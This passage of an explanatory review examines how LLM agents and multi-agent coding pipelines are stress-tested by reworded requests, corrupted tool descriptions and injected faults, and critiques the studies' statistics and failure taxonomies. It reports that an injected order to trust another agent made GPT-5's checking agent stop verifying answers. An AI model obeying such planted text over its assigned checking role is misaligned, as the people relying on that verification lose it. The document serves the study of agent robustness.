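| Navigation, open source | 209 | 116 | 49 | 56 |
| Navigation, BMW | 191 | 142 | 126 | 123 |
| Car control, open source | 133 | 76 | 66 | 40 |

STELLAR-DS clearly finds fewer failures than STELLAR. To measure variety, the researchers grouped similar failures into clusters, drew the same number of failures from each method and counted how many clusters each sample covered. Averaged over all systems, STELLAR covered 72% of the clusters and STELLAR-DS covered 78%. Random testing, which uses no guidance, also covered 78%.

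Guidance helps STELLAR-DS find more failures than random testing in the same time, but when equal numbers of failures are compared, its failures are no more varied. A developer fixing the system mainly wants to know how many causes there are, and the clusters are only a proxy for causes. They group failures by the text of the request and the response, and two failures with the same cause can look very different.

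Guided search usually finds more failures than unguided search for the same budget, at least when the inputs have clear features or the agent's behaviour is visible. For reworded programming problems, where neither the features nor the right signal is obvious, it still needs to be compared with random rewording.

### How searching multiplies chance failures

Each additional mutant is another chance for an unlucky series of runs. Suppose again that rewording has no effect and the pipeline passes each run with probability p. If the search tries m mutants of the same seed and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of them fails all ten is

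$$1 - \left(1 - (1-p)^{10}\right)^m$$

The table uses m = 15, the number of times Lyu and colleagues allow the search to select one problem. The last column assumes that the search stops at the first recorded failure and that the tester then reruns that mutant ten times.

| Chance of passing a single run | One mutant fails all ten runs | At least one of 15 mutants does | The recorded mutant also fails ten fresh runs |
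|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 99.8% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% | 82% | 9% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 35% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.001% |

If the pipeline solves a problem 10% of the time, testing it will almost certainly produce a recorded failure, even if every mutant is an exact copy of the original. At a 30% solve rate, a rule that seemed fairly safe for a single mutant is wrong about a third of the time.

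Suppose a pool has 100 seeds, of which 80 have a pass rate of 90%, ten have 50%, five have 30% and five have 10%. Even if wording has no effect on any of them, a search with 15 mutants per seed will record about seven failures. Running each failing mutant ten more times reduces that number to about two. These reruns add about 70 runs to a search that can take up to 15,000, so there is little reason to skip them.

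The confirmation runs have to be fresh, because the original ten are the reason the mutant was recorded and can't also confirm it. The search also shouldn't resume whenever a confirmation fails, because the confirmation then becomes part of the search. For a seed with a pass rate of 10%, 15 mutants would produce at least one confirmed failure 86% of the time.

Nearly all the chance failures that survive confirmation come from the least reliable seeds, and the tester can exclude most of these seeds before the search begins. For example, the tester could admit a seed only if it passes at least five of ten fresh runs. A seed with a true pass rate of 10% would get through 0.2% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% almost always would. The tester can also rerun the unchanged seed as a control, but it needs as many tries as the search gave its mutants. Comparing the mutant selected from 15 with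 a single run of the seed would make rewording look harmful even when it isn't.

Trying more mutants during a search also produces more invalid ones, and fresh runs don't remove them. If 0.8% of mutants are invalid, as in the sample Lyu and colleagues checked by hand, about 11% of seeds with 15 mutants each will have at least one invalid mutant, and the score may steer the search towards it.

### What a found failure says about ordinary use

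Even when every recorded failure is real and valid, the share of problems with at least one failure can be far higher than the failure rate for users. Suppose there are 100 problems, each with many possible wordings, and 5% of each problem's wordings always make the pipeline fail. A user who picks a wording at random has a 5% chance of failure. A tester who tries 15 random wordings of each problem will find a failing one for about 54 of the 100 problems. A good guided search of the same pipeline would find failing wordings for even more problems.

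The results for trained rewordings show the same effect with real data. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5 failed on 6.2% of the TruthfulQA questions after one rewording, and on 14.6% when an error on any of five rewordings counted as a failure. The model that wrote the rewordings had been trained to make them difficult, so neither number is the failure rate for users.

Guided search is a good way to show that failures exist and to collect examples that help developers fix them. Estimating how often users will encounter these failures requires a sample of wordings that resembles what people write, chosen without looking at the test results.

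## What the tests have found so far

Lyu and colleagues report the most detailed results for coding pipelines. Several studies from 2026 cover newer models and other kinds of agents, but most test a single model or agent instead of a pipeline, and they don't all measure the same thing.

### Three coding pipelines

Lyu and colleagues searched for rewordings that cause failures in three pipelines. Self-Collaboration has separate agents for planning, coding and testing. MetaGPT uses five agents to imitate a software company. PairCoder has a navigator agent that writes several plans and picks one.

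Each pipeline ran on three models and four sets of problems. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems, and MBPP has short, basic exercises. The problems in CodeContest come from programming competitions, and those in CoderEval come from real GitHub projects.

The study reports relative drops in pass@10 of 7.9% to 83.3%. With exactly ten runs per problem, pass@10 is the share of problems that the pipeline solved at least once. A problem stops counting as solved when the search records a failure. The table shows how many problems each pipeline solved before the search and how many were left after it, calculated from the published shares.

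| Pipeline and model | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeContest | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Collaboration, GPT-3.5 | 116 → 78 (33%) | 256 → 196 (23%) | 18 → 6 (67%) | 27 → 16 (41%) |
| Self-Collaboration, GPT-4o | 136 → 113 (17%) | 295 → 246 (17%) | 56 → 35 (38%) | 31 → 19 (39%) |
| Self-Collaboration, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 119 → 91 (24%) | 275 → 212 (23%) | 16 → 4 (75%) | 24 → 9 (63%) |
| MetaGPT, GPT-3.5 | 116 → 67 (42%) | 284 → 246 (13%) | 13 → 4 (69%) | 26 → 19 (27%) |
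| MetaGPT, GPT-4o | 134 → 110 (18%) | 298 → 260 (13%) | 51 → 31 (39%) | 29 → 21 (28%) |
| MetaGPT, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 121 → 97 (20%) | 291 → 255 (12%) | 25 → 4 (84%) | 25 → 16 (36%) |
| PairCoder, GPT-3.5 | 127 → 112 (12%) | 312 → 287 (8%) | 39 → 17 (56%) | 26 → 6 (77%) |
| PairCoder, GPT-4o | 139 → 125 (10%) | 315 → 290 (8%) | 87 → 73 (16%) | 30 → 10 (67%) |
| PairCoder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 140 → 126 (10%) | 300 → 274 (9%) | 46 → 26 (43%) | 29 → 17 (41%) |

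The largest drop was from 25 solved problems to 4, for MetaGPT with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on CodeContest. The paper gives this as 83.3%, although 21 of 25 is 84%. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 95%. The smallest drop, for PairCoder with GPT-4o on MBPP, is based on 315 problems.

The paper's reported drop of 43.6% for PairCoder with GPT-3.5 on CodeContest looks like a mistake. That figure is the share of problems it still solved (17 of 39), so the drop is 56%.

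Across all 36 combinations, the search broke 854 of 4,372 solved problems, or about 20%. It broke an average of 14% on MBPP, 20% on HumanEval, 43% on CodeContest and 46% on CoderEval.

PairCoder held up best on the first three sets of problems, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to its choice among several plans. On CoderEval, it did worst with two of the three models. They say this is because PairCoder improves its code by running it on public example tests, which CoderEval doesn't provide. MetaGPT did relatively well on MBPP and CoderEval, whose short questions resemble the brief requests it was designed for. These explanations are plausible, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test them, for example by removing plan selection from PairCoder.

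Lyu and colleagues also conclude that pipelines are more sensitive on long and complex problems. The table is consistent with this conclusion, but the test itself could produce some of the pattern.

One reason is that the search could try more wordings per problem on the small sets. If each combination had its own budget of about 1,000 mutants, the search could try about three wordings for each of MBPP's 315 problems, but up to the limit of 15 for each problem in a set of 25. In the earlier example, where 5% of the wordings of every problem fail, 15 tries break 54% of the problems and three break 14%. These figures are fairly close to the actual averages for the two hardest sets and MBPP, respectively. The number of tries can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same budget allows about eight per problem on HumanEval, which would break 34%, and the actual average was 20%.

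Chance is another reason. Problems that a pipeline solves only occasionally are probably more common among the hard ones, and they tend to fail at some point in a long search however they are worded. The study didn't rerun the unchanged problems as a control, so it can't show how many of the 21 problems MetaGPT lost in its largest drop are of this kind.

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the same pipelines could behave very differently on current models. The table is therefore best read as a first measurement of coding pipelines.

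### Ten recent models with corrupted information

Of these studies, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models. It ran ten models in the same agent software, Codex CLI, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks across many software applications, and grades each one as pass or fail.

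The tests changed one of four things the agent reads: the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the context from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. Each change removed something important, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. This makes twelve kinds of change, so each model ran every task once unchanged and once with each kind of change.

Only a few of the twelve, such as adding a long backstory to the request, come close to rewording. When necessary information is missing, the agent can ask a simulated user for it, and the test partly measures whether it does.

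The table shows the score on the unchanged tasks, the average score on the changed ones and the relative drop. The second column is a general capability score from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Capability | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
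| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0 → 7.1 (40.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 (14.1%) | 24.0 → 16.4 (31.7%) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 → 8.3 (48.1%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 (40.5%) | 24.0 → 18.7 (22.1%) |

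Every model performed worse on both benchmarks, with average drops of 21.8% and 26.4%. The drops for individual models are much less certain, especially on Toolathlon. GLM-5.2 scored 16 there by solving four of 25 tasks in its single unchanged run. Its drop was 56%, but it would have been 41% if the model had solved three tasks in that run, or 65% if it had solved five.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that which tasks suffer depends more on where the information is changed than on how. This doesn't mean that changes in one place cause larger drops than changes in another. For each pair of the twelve changes, they calculated how closely the damage across tasks was correlated. The correlation averaged 0.45 for two changes to the same place, such as an omission and an error in the user's request, and 0.37 for two changes of the same type in different places. The difference of 0.08 has a 95%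 confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.15, so the evidence is fairly weak.

The size of the drop depended strongly on the benchmark. Changes to the written procedure caused the largest drop on APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request caused by far the largest drop on Toolathlon.

Subtle changes sometimes did more harm than conspicuous ones. For Hunyuan-3-High, a false tool description lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5 and adding a fake one by 4. A missing tool is easy to notice, but an agent can call a wrongly described tool without getting an error. This comparison is tentative because the groups had only about 20 runs each and covered different tasks.

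Success rates also don't show when an agent needs more tokens to succeed. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on a changed task, it used 73% more tokens on average than on an unchanged one. The median barely changed, because a few very long runs accounted for the increase.

### Rewording and typos in tool calls

Zhou and colleagues separated rewording from other disturbances. They tested 21 models on 199 requests that each required a tool call. Twenty were open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's o4-mini.

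Typos and reworded requests or descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points for every model, and by 2.7 points on average. Each model's result is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, so no single drop is clear evidence of an effect. But accuracy fell in all 21 comparisons, which suggests a small real effect.

Other changes lowered scores much more. Adding a tool with the same name as the correct one, or with a similar function, typically reduced them by 10 to 20 points, and misleading information about the tools reduced them by about 40. In one version, the user asks for a cheap option and a wrong tool has "Budget" in its name, although its description lists a higher price. Models often chose that tool because of its name.

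Errors while a tool was running lowered scores by about 30 points. The test replaced the result of the first call with an error message and graded the model's next attempt. A model that gave up scored zero. That penalty is reasonable after a timeout, but one of the six messages reported invalid or expired login details. In that case, telling the user may be better than trying the same call again.

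*ReliabilityBench* found a larger effect from changed requests. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks such as booking meetings and handling support tickets. The stronger of its two settings combined rewording with irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of a request. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.88% to 88.12%, and GPT-4o's from 95% to 88.75%. Half the runs at each setting also included simulated faults such as timeouts.

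Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original wording and 141 of 160 with the new wording. Each set of 160 runs covered only 20 tasks, with eight runs per task. Two tasks that always succeeded in their original wording and almost always failed in the new one could account for all 14 lost successes, so the result is weak evidence about how many kinds of task are affected.

### Similar answers and correct answers

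*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* reports that a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was the most stable of the seven tested, with 79.6% of its responses unchanged. The study used 19 science and maths problems, each in eight versions including the original, and ran each version once. The models worked without tools or other agents.

A response counted as stable if its embedding similarity to the reference solution changed by less than 0.05. This doesn't measure correctness, since a model can be consistently wrong and embeddings can miss a changed digit. The percentages also correspond to 152 comparisons per model (19 times eight), so they seem to include the unchanged problems. One of the eight versions added contrasts with other scenarios and, according to the study, doesn't strictly preserve the meaning.

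The study concludes that larger models tend to be less stable, but its own stability rates mostly point the other way:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30B and 235B) | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes (70B and 405B) | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | 27.0% | 64.5% |

The smaller model was more stable only in the Qwen3 family. The study also limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length. The low rate for the smaller gpt-oss model could therefore partly reflect unfinished answers.

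Romanou and colleagues measured accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped changes to the input into four categories and reported the worst change in each, averaged over the benchmarks. Rewording by GPT-4o lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 1.2 for the open models, but by 5.7 for GPT-5. The worst word-level change, such as a typo or a split word, lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might be more stable in its normal setting.

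Romanou and colleagues point out that an LLM may standardise the language when it rewords inputs, so the small drops after LLM rewording may understate the effect of differences between real users.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

A drop of 84% and a drop of 3 points look like results for a terrible system and an excellent one. But they come from different measurements:

| Study | What was tested | Which figure it reports | Result |
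|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Three coding pipelines, reworded problems | Worst wording found by search | 8% to 84% of solved problems lost |
| Romanou and colleagues | Eight single models, typos, rewording and added text | Worst of a fixed set of changes | 2.6 to 11.5 points lost |
| Zhou and colleagues | 21 tool-calling models, rewording and typos | Average over fixed changes | Less than 5 points lost |
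| Zhou and colleagues | The same models, misleading tools and runtime errors | Average over corrupted information and faults | About 40 and 30 points lost |
| *ReliabilityBench* | Two models in two agent designs, changed requests | Average over changed requests | 6 to 9 points lost |
| *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* | Seven single models, reworded problems | Share of similar responses | 27% to 80% stable |
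| Xu and colleagues | Ten models in one agent design | Average over corrupted information | 22% and 26% of the score lost |

Two pipelines can rank in opposite orders on worst-case and average failure rates. Suppose pipeline A fails on 5% of the wordings of every problem, while pipeline B fails on every wording of 10% of the problems and never fails on the rest. A is better on average, with a 5% failure rate for users, compared with 10% for B. But a search that tries 15 random wordings per problem will find a failure on about 54% of the problems for A and only 10% for B, so B does better if only the search results are compared.

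When a test corrupts the information an agent receives, the agent may fail even if it understood the request perfectly, for example by following a false tool description. To succeed, it has to notice the error or recover from it, which isn't necessary after a rewording that preserves the meaning. A large drop in performance on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how the agent handles ordinary differences in phrasing.

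DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 41 points on APEX-Agents and GLM-5.2 lost about 9 on Toolathlon, but GLM-5.2 lost a larger share of its original score because it started lower. The total reported by Lyu and colleagues can only fall, while the other accuracy figures include tasks that happened to go better after the change. The failure counts for U-Fuzz, the memory tester, can't be included in the table because they count different failures and aren't rates.

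### Whether stronger models are more stable

Lyu and colleagues conclude that stronger models make pipelines more stable. Pipelines using GPT-4o had a smaller drop than those using GPT-3.5 in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was MetaGPT on CoderEval. Overall, the search caused failures on 16.7% of the problems solved with GPT-4o and 22.5% of those solved with GPT-3.5.

Both problems with the test also affect this comparison and probably favour GPT-4o. A stronger model is likely to solve its problems more reliably, so fewer of them will fail ten times by chance. It also solves more problems, which leaves fewer tries for each.

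The results for recent models point weakly in the same direction. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, the three most capable models in the test by Xu and colleagues, had an average relative drop less than half that of the other seven. But the correlation between capability and stability was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point in capability, yet one lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and the other lost 46.6%. The models' ranking on one benchmark also barely predicted their ranking on the other.

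A model's size alone doesn't reliably predict how many points it will lose. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 lost an average of 5.7 points with 70 billion parameters and 11.5 with 8 billion. But GPT-5 lost 5.1, more than the 3.6 lost by the much smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. In the tool-calling tests by Zhou and colleagues, LoopTool lost more points with 32 billion parameters than with 8 billion, both when given misleading tools (51 versus 43) and when it met runtime errors (40 versus 30).

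Stronger models are probably somewhat more stable on average, but models of similar strength differ enough that a developer has to test the particular model on the particular kind of task.

### Whether more agents help

There is much less evidence about whether the number of agents matters. Lyu and colleagues found that coding pipelines can fail when problems are reworded. But they didn't run any of their models alone on the same reworded problems, so their results don't show whether splitting the work between agents makes such failures more or less common.

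Across all models and problems, the guided search made Self-Collaboration fail on 25% of the problems it had previously solved, compared with 20% for MetaGPT and 14% for PairCoder. These results don't establish whether more agents make a pipeline more robust. MetaGPT has more agents than Self-Collaboration and did slightly better, but the pipelines also differ in their instructions, planning and use of tests. PairCoder's results suggest that choosing among several plans may help more than adding roles.

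*ReliabilityBench* compared two designs for a single agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures. Under the stronger changes to the requests, ReAct's success rate with Gemini fell from 97.5% to 90%, and Reflexion's from 96.3% to 86.3%. *ReliabilityBench* concludes that simpler designs are more robust. Each percentage comes from 80 runs, so ReAct lost six successes and Reflexion lost eight, and the conclusion rests on that difference of two runs.

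A fair test would give the same reworded problems to a single model and to a pipeline built on that model, allow both the same computing budget, and rerun the original wording on both. None of the six studies does this, and none runs a multi-agent coding pipeline on a model released in 2026.

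## Finding where in the pipeline the failure arises

Because a count of failures doesn't show which agent caused them, Lyu and colleagues read the plans and programs behind a sample of the failures they found. They concluded that most arise in the handover from the planner to the coder, and call this the planner-coder gap. The plan is logically correct but leaves out a detail, which the coder then gets wrong.

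### From request to code

They model a coding pipeline as a chain of three steps. The planner turns the request r into a set of requirements R, and then turns the requirements into a list of logic steps L. The coder turns those steps into a program c:

$$R = P_{\text{req}}(r), \qquad L = P_{\text{logic}}(R), \qquad c = A(L)$$

In this model, the coder works from L alone. If a detail of the request doesn't make it into L, even a very capable coder has to guess it.

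The task in problem 26 of HumanEval is to write a program to "remove all duplicates in the input list". To pass the tests, the program must delete every element that appears more than once, so 4, 7, 7, 9 should become 4, 9. The planner wrote "remove all duplicates" in its plan without explaining what counts as a duplicate. The coder's program kept one copy of each element, which gives 4, 7, 9.

Many programmers would probably read "remove duplicates" the way the coder did, so the source of the failure depends on the request the planner received. If the request defined the phrase or gave an example, the planner dropped that information. If it contained only the phrase, the request was ambiguous and the planner had no further detail to pass on.

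### What the failures looked like

Lyu and colleagues randomly sampled 20% of more than 700 failures. Two software developers developed the categories on a small pilot set and then sorted the remaining cases independently.

| Category | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planner-coder gap: the plan is correct but the code is wrong | 113 | 75.3% |
| The plan itself is wrong | 23 | 15.3% |
| Invalid: the original request is ambiguous | 14 | 9.3% |

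With 150 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the first share is about 68% to 82%. Cohen's kappa for the developers' agreement was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If that kappa covers these three categories, the developers gave the same label about 95% of the time, compared with 60% expected by chance.

Invalid cases are more than ten times as common here as in the hand-checked sample of mutants, where they made up 0.8%. Some increase is expected among failures, but the two figures also measure slightly different things, since the figure here counts requests that were ambiguous before rewording.

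The developers divided the gap into five error patterns. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the coder got wrong | Failures | Share of the gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A core concept | 37 | 32.7% | "Remove all duplicates", read as keeping one copy |
| A condition | 25 | 22.1% | In HumanEval-128, the plan combines the signs and the sum of the numbers, and the coder leaves out the special rule for zero |
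| An edge case | 22 | 19.5% | The plan says to handle an empty substring, but not what the result should be |
| Complex logic | 18 | 15.9% | "Sort the coordinates of each row by columns" |
| A relational phrase | 11 | 9.7% | "At least as much as" |

The patterns overlap. For example, a zero in the list could also count as an edge case. They are more useful as a list of details that plans tend to leave out than as five separate causes.

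### What reading a trace can't show

A trace, the record of what each agent wrote and did, shows where an error became visible but not what would have prevented it.

In HumanEval-128, the request included a rule for zero that the plan didn't explain. Lyu and colleagues call this plan correct and count the failure as a gap between agents. Another reader could call the plan incomplete and blame the planner. The two developers' high kappa doesn't settle this, because they built the categories together and then applied the same definitions.

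The pipeline had also solved all these problems in their original wording, so blaming the plan for a failure after rewording requires showing that the plan got worse. The original plans were available, because the search used them to calculate its plan reward, but Lyu and colleagues don't report comparing the two plans in their failure analysis. If both plans contain only "remove all duplicates", the same vague plan once led to a correct program, and something else, perhaps chance, caused the different outcome.

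They also examined only failures. Plans are usually much shorter than the programs they describe, so many plans that led to correct programs probably leave out details too. If 70% of the successful plans had the same kind of omission, finding it in 75% of the failed ones would be only weak evidence that it causes failures.

Even a successful repair doesn't prove what caused a failure. Lyu and colleagues added a monitor agent and extra rewordings to bridge the gap, but in one pipeline these changes also fixed 57% of the failures the team had attributed to wrong plans.

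### An experiment that would decide it

A better test would save the plan from a failed run and change only what the coder receives. Each row of the table describes one version of this test, and each version would run the coder at least ten times on the same reworded problem.

| What the coder receives | What a higher pass rate than in the first row would suggest |
|---|---|
| The saved plan | This is the control |
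| The saved plan and the reworded request | The coder needed something that the plan left out |
| The plan for the original wording | Rewording made the plan worse |
| The reworded request without a plan | The plan did more harm than good |

If the coder passes one run in ten with the saved plan and eight in ten when it also sees the request, the likely cause is a detail missing from the plan. If it passes one in ten both times, the coder probably can't write the program, or the request is unclear. The control should include extra text, such as a second copy of the plan, in case a longer prompt changes the result by itself.

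The experiment also needs to test a single model on the same wordings, because a single model can misread "remove all duplicates" too. If it fails about as often as the pipeline, dividing the work among agents isn't the problem, although Lyu and colleagues describe the gap as a structural flaw of multi-agent systems.

Replacing a whole agent locates a failure less precisely. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a planner directs an executor, and found that a weak planner lowers performance on ordinary tasks more than a weak executor does. This could be because weak planners leave out details or because their plans are wrong, and the result doesn't show which.

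### Breaking one part on purpose

Fault injection works in the opposite direction, by damaging one part of a working system and checking whether the system still succeeds. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (February 2026) defined 15 types of fault for multi-agent systems. Eight arise within an agent, such as a made-up fact or a wrong argument to a tool. The other seven affect how the agents work together, such as conflicting instructions or a message that returns to its sender. The researchers injected these faults by changing prompts, rewriting an agent's output before the next agent or tool received it, or redirecting messages.

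They tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT wrote programs for HumanEval. Table-Critic answered questions about tables, with one agent checking another's answers. Camel used two agents to shop in a simulated web store. The score is the share of tasks a system still solved with a fault present, out of those it solved without the fault. The table shows the results for MetaGPT, with ranges covering the two models.

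| Fault | Solved tasks that MetaGPT still solved |
|---|---|
| Messages repeated, sent back or sent to the wrong agents | Over 93% |
| Important details removed from the plan | Over 90% |
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44% to 56% |
| False information in an agent's output | 23% to 45% |
| Two conflicting roles given to one agent | 24% to 32% |
| A conflicting or vague user request | At most 14% |
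| An order to trust another agent unconditionally | As low as 0% |

The second row comes closest to a test of the planner-coder gap. Removing the details from the plan broke fewer than 10% of MetaGPT's programs, though it should have broken many if the coder depended on those details. Jia and colleagues attribute this to MetaGPT's shared message pool, where agents can look up earlier messages. Its coder may therefore have more information than the logic steps, contrary to the model above.

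This weakens the case for the gap in MetaGPT but doesn't rule out the gap. GPT-5 solved 99% of the HumanEval problems without faults, and may be able to write these programs almost regardless of the plan. Lyu and colleagues used older models and reworded problems.

Camel kept about 67% of its solved tasks when it lost important information, and Jia and colleagues estimated the shared message pool's advantage at about 25 percentage points. However, each task ran only once, and Camel solved 33% to 38% of its tasks without faults, so without a rerun control we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the pool.

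The result for unclear requests is also hard to interpret. In one example, the injected fault changes "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately". That removes the sorting instruction, so a failure isn't evidence of a weak pipeline.

The effect of a fault can depend heavily on the model. When the checking agent in Table-Critic was told to trust the other agent's answers, the system running DeepSeek-V3 still solved 71% of the tasks it had solved without that instruction, but the system running GPT-5 solved only 6%. GPT-5 usually obeyed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the answers.

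A paired design makes the effect of a fault easier to measure. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran the same tasks with and without one wrong argument in the agent's first tool call. For example, the agent might ask for the weather in London and receive the weather in Manchester. A program then checked the tool calls, the final state and the answer.

Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the runs with the fault, an increase of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). In 286 pairs only the run with the fault was wrong, and in 47 only the normal run was wrong. Each version ran once, so the 47 pairs give a sense of how much results vary between runs. In 157 of the 286 pairs, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

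The choice of oracle nearly hid this effect. When three LLM judges assessed the same pairs by majority vote, the increase was only 2.5 points. The judges compared answers with references that described the task but did not contain the correct values.

A fault can also fail to reach the part it is meant to test. Gemini-2.0-Flash used no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with the fault, usually because it wrote a final answer before the tool could run. Its nearly unchanged error rate, 94.9% without the fault and 95.4% with it, is therefore little evidence that it can withstand the fault. In the pairs where the changed call ran without errors, the error rate across all models rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram treats this larger increase as descriptive, because the comparison selects pairs by what happened after the injection.

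An earlier version of the study tried to identify the stage at which agents stop a wrong value or pass it on. Gurram withdrew that analysis after finding that the stage score didn't measure this. Under one of the scoring rules, a run counted as reaching the second stage only if its final answer was wrong, so the calculated chance of failure from there was always 100%.

These experiments used single agents, so they don't test the handover from a planner to a coder. Fault injection also shows only that a fault can cause failures. Removing a detail from a plan might break a program even if real planners rarely leave that detail out.

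### Replaying a failed run with one change

One can find the cause of a particular failure by returning to the failed run, correcting one step and letting the system continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as a cause if at least one of them leads to success. *ReCast* (2026) calls a step a decisive error if correcting it makes the run succeed, and treats the earliest decisive error as the root cause.

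Both definitions need a control, because the agent might succeed on a second try without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes one. The study collected 62 failed runs from agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. A second model reads each failed run, picks a step and writes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

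In the control, the agent restarted from a random step with its original action and still succeeded 27.7% of the time. If every attempt had that chance of success, a method that tries five useless replacements at a step and blames the step if any one of them succeeds would be wrong about 80% of the time (1 − 0.723⁵ ≈ 0.80).

A failure may not have a single location. In one failed run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models tested replaced the e-mail at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one of five in the control. Two other models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up a particular order. The agent then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none in the control.

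Both changes repair the run, so both steps are valid locations. The checker found the error in the e-mail, but the agent may have missed the information it needed at the earlier step. Locating a failure means finding a step where a change would have prevented it. Explaining the failure also requires knowing why the agent went wrong, which a successful replay may not show. Canale and Soulis note that their score is based on whether an intervention works, and that the step it changes may not be the earliest cause.

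Many earlier benchmarks for locating failures compare a diagnosis with a label from a person or a model. Canale and Soulis cite work showing that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on some of these benchmarks. In their own test, they measured how often each model picked the step that most other models chose and how well its corrections worked. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.43. That number is uncertain because it comes from 13 models whose repair scores didn't differ significantly.

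Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any of the models, and some failures may need more than one correction. *DCFA* (2026) allows for this by attributing the failure to the step whose correction reduces it most. This could matter in a coding pipeline when the plan leaves out two details, because adding only one of them wouldn't make the program pass.

### Where the taxonomies disagree

Cemri, Pan and colleagues classified failures from a wider range of systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (March 2025), which introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They identified 14 types of failure from 150 traces, then had an LLM label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. Agreement between the LLM's labels and human labels was 0.77 (kappa).

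MAST sorts failures into three broad categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. System design accounts for 44.2% of the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists 32.3% for misalignment, including only 0.8% for withholding information, the failure that sounds closest to the planner-coder gap. The paper presents these shares as results for its own agents, but its system-design figures match MAST's, so the others probably come from MAST too.

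A share of 0.8% seems to contradict the 75.3% of Lyu and colleagues, but much of the difference could come from the labels. The failure on "remove all duplicates" could fit at least four of MAST's types:

| Reading of the failure | MAST type | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner didn't pass on the definition | Withholding information | Misalignment | 0.8% |
| The coder guessed when it should have asked | Failing to ask for clarification | Misalignment | 6.8% |
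| The program didn't do what the task required | Disobeying the task specification | System design | 11.8% |
| The tester accepted the wrong program | Incorrect verification | Verification | 9.1% |

Jia and colleagues classify failures in yet another way. They list the loss of important details from a plan as a planning fault within one agent, but elsewhere in the paper they list it as a memory fault. Lyu and colleagues treat the same kind of loss as a fault between two agents.

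The studies also examined different failures. Lyu and colleagues included only problems that the pipeline could already solve, which probably makes wrong plans rarer in their sample than in ordinary use. MAST's traces don't have this restriction and cover other tasks and systems.

MAST has changed between versions. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an earlier version, had 18 types in four categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites another version, in which misalignment's share was 36.9%. Newer taxonomies add types that MAST doesn't have. For example, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep private information, and finds no MAST equivalent for a type it calls "wording-driven discovery".

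A taxonomy can suggest what to change, but its percentages don't show how many failures each change would prevent. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that root causes are hard to verify, but they tested one directly by improving the role descriptions in ChatDev, a pipeline that imitates a software company. They reported a 9.4% increase in its success rate.

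## Repairs and what their retests show

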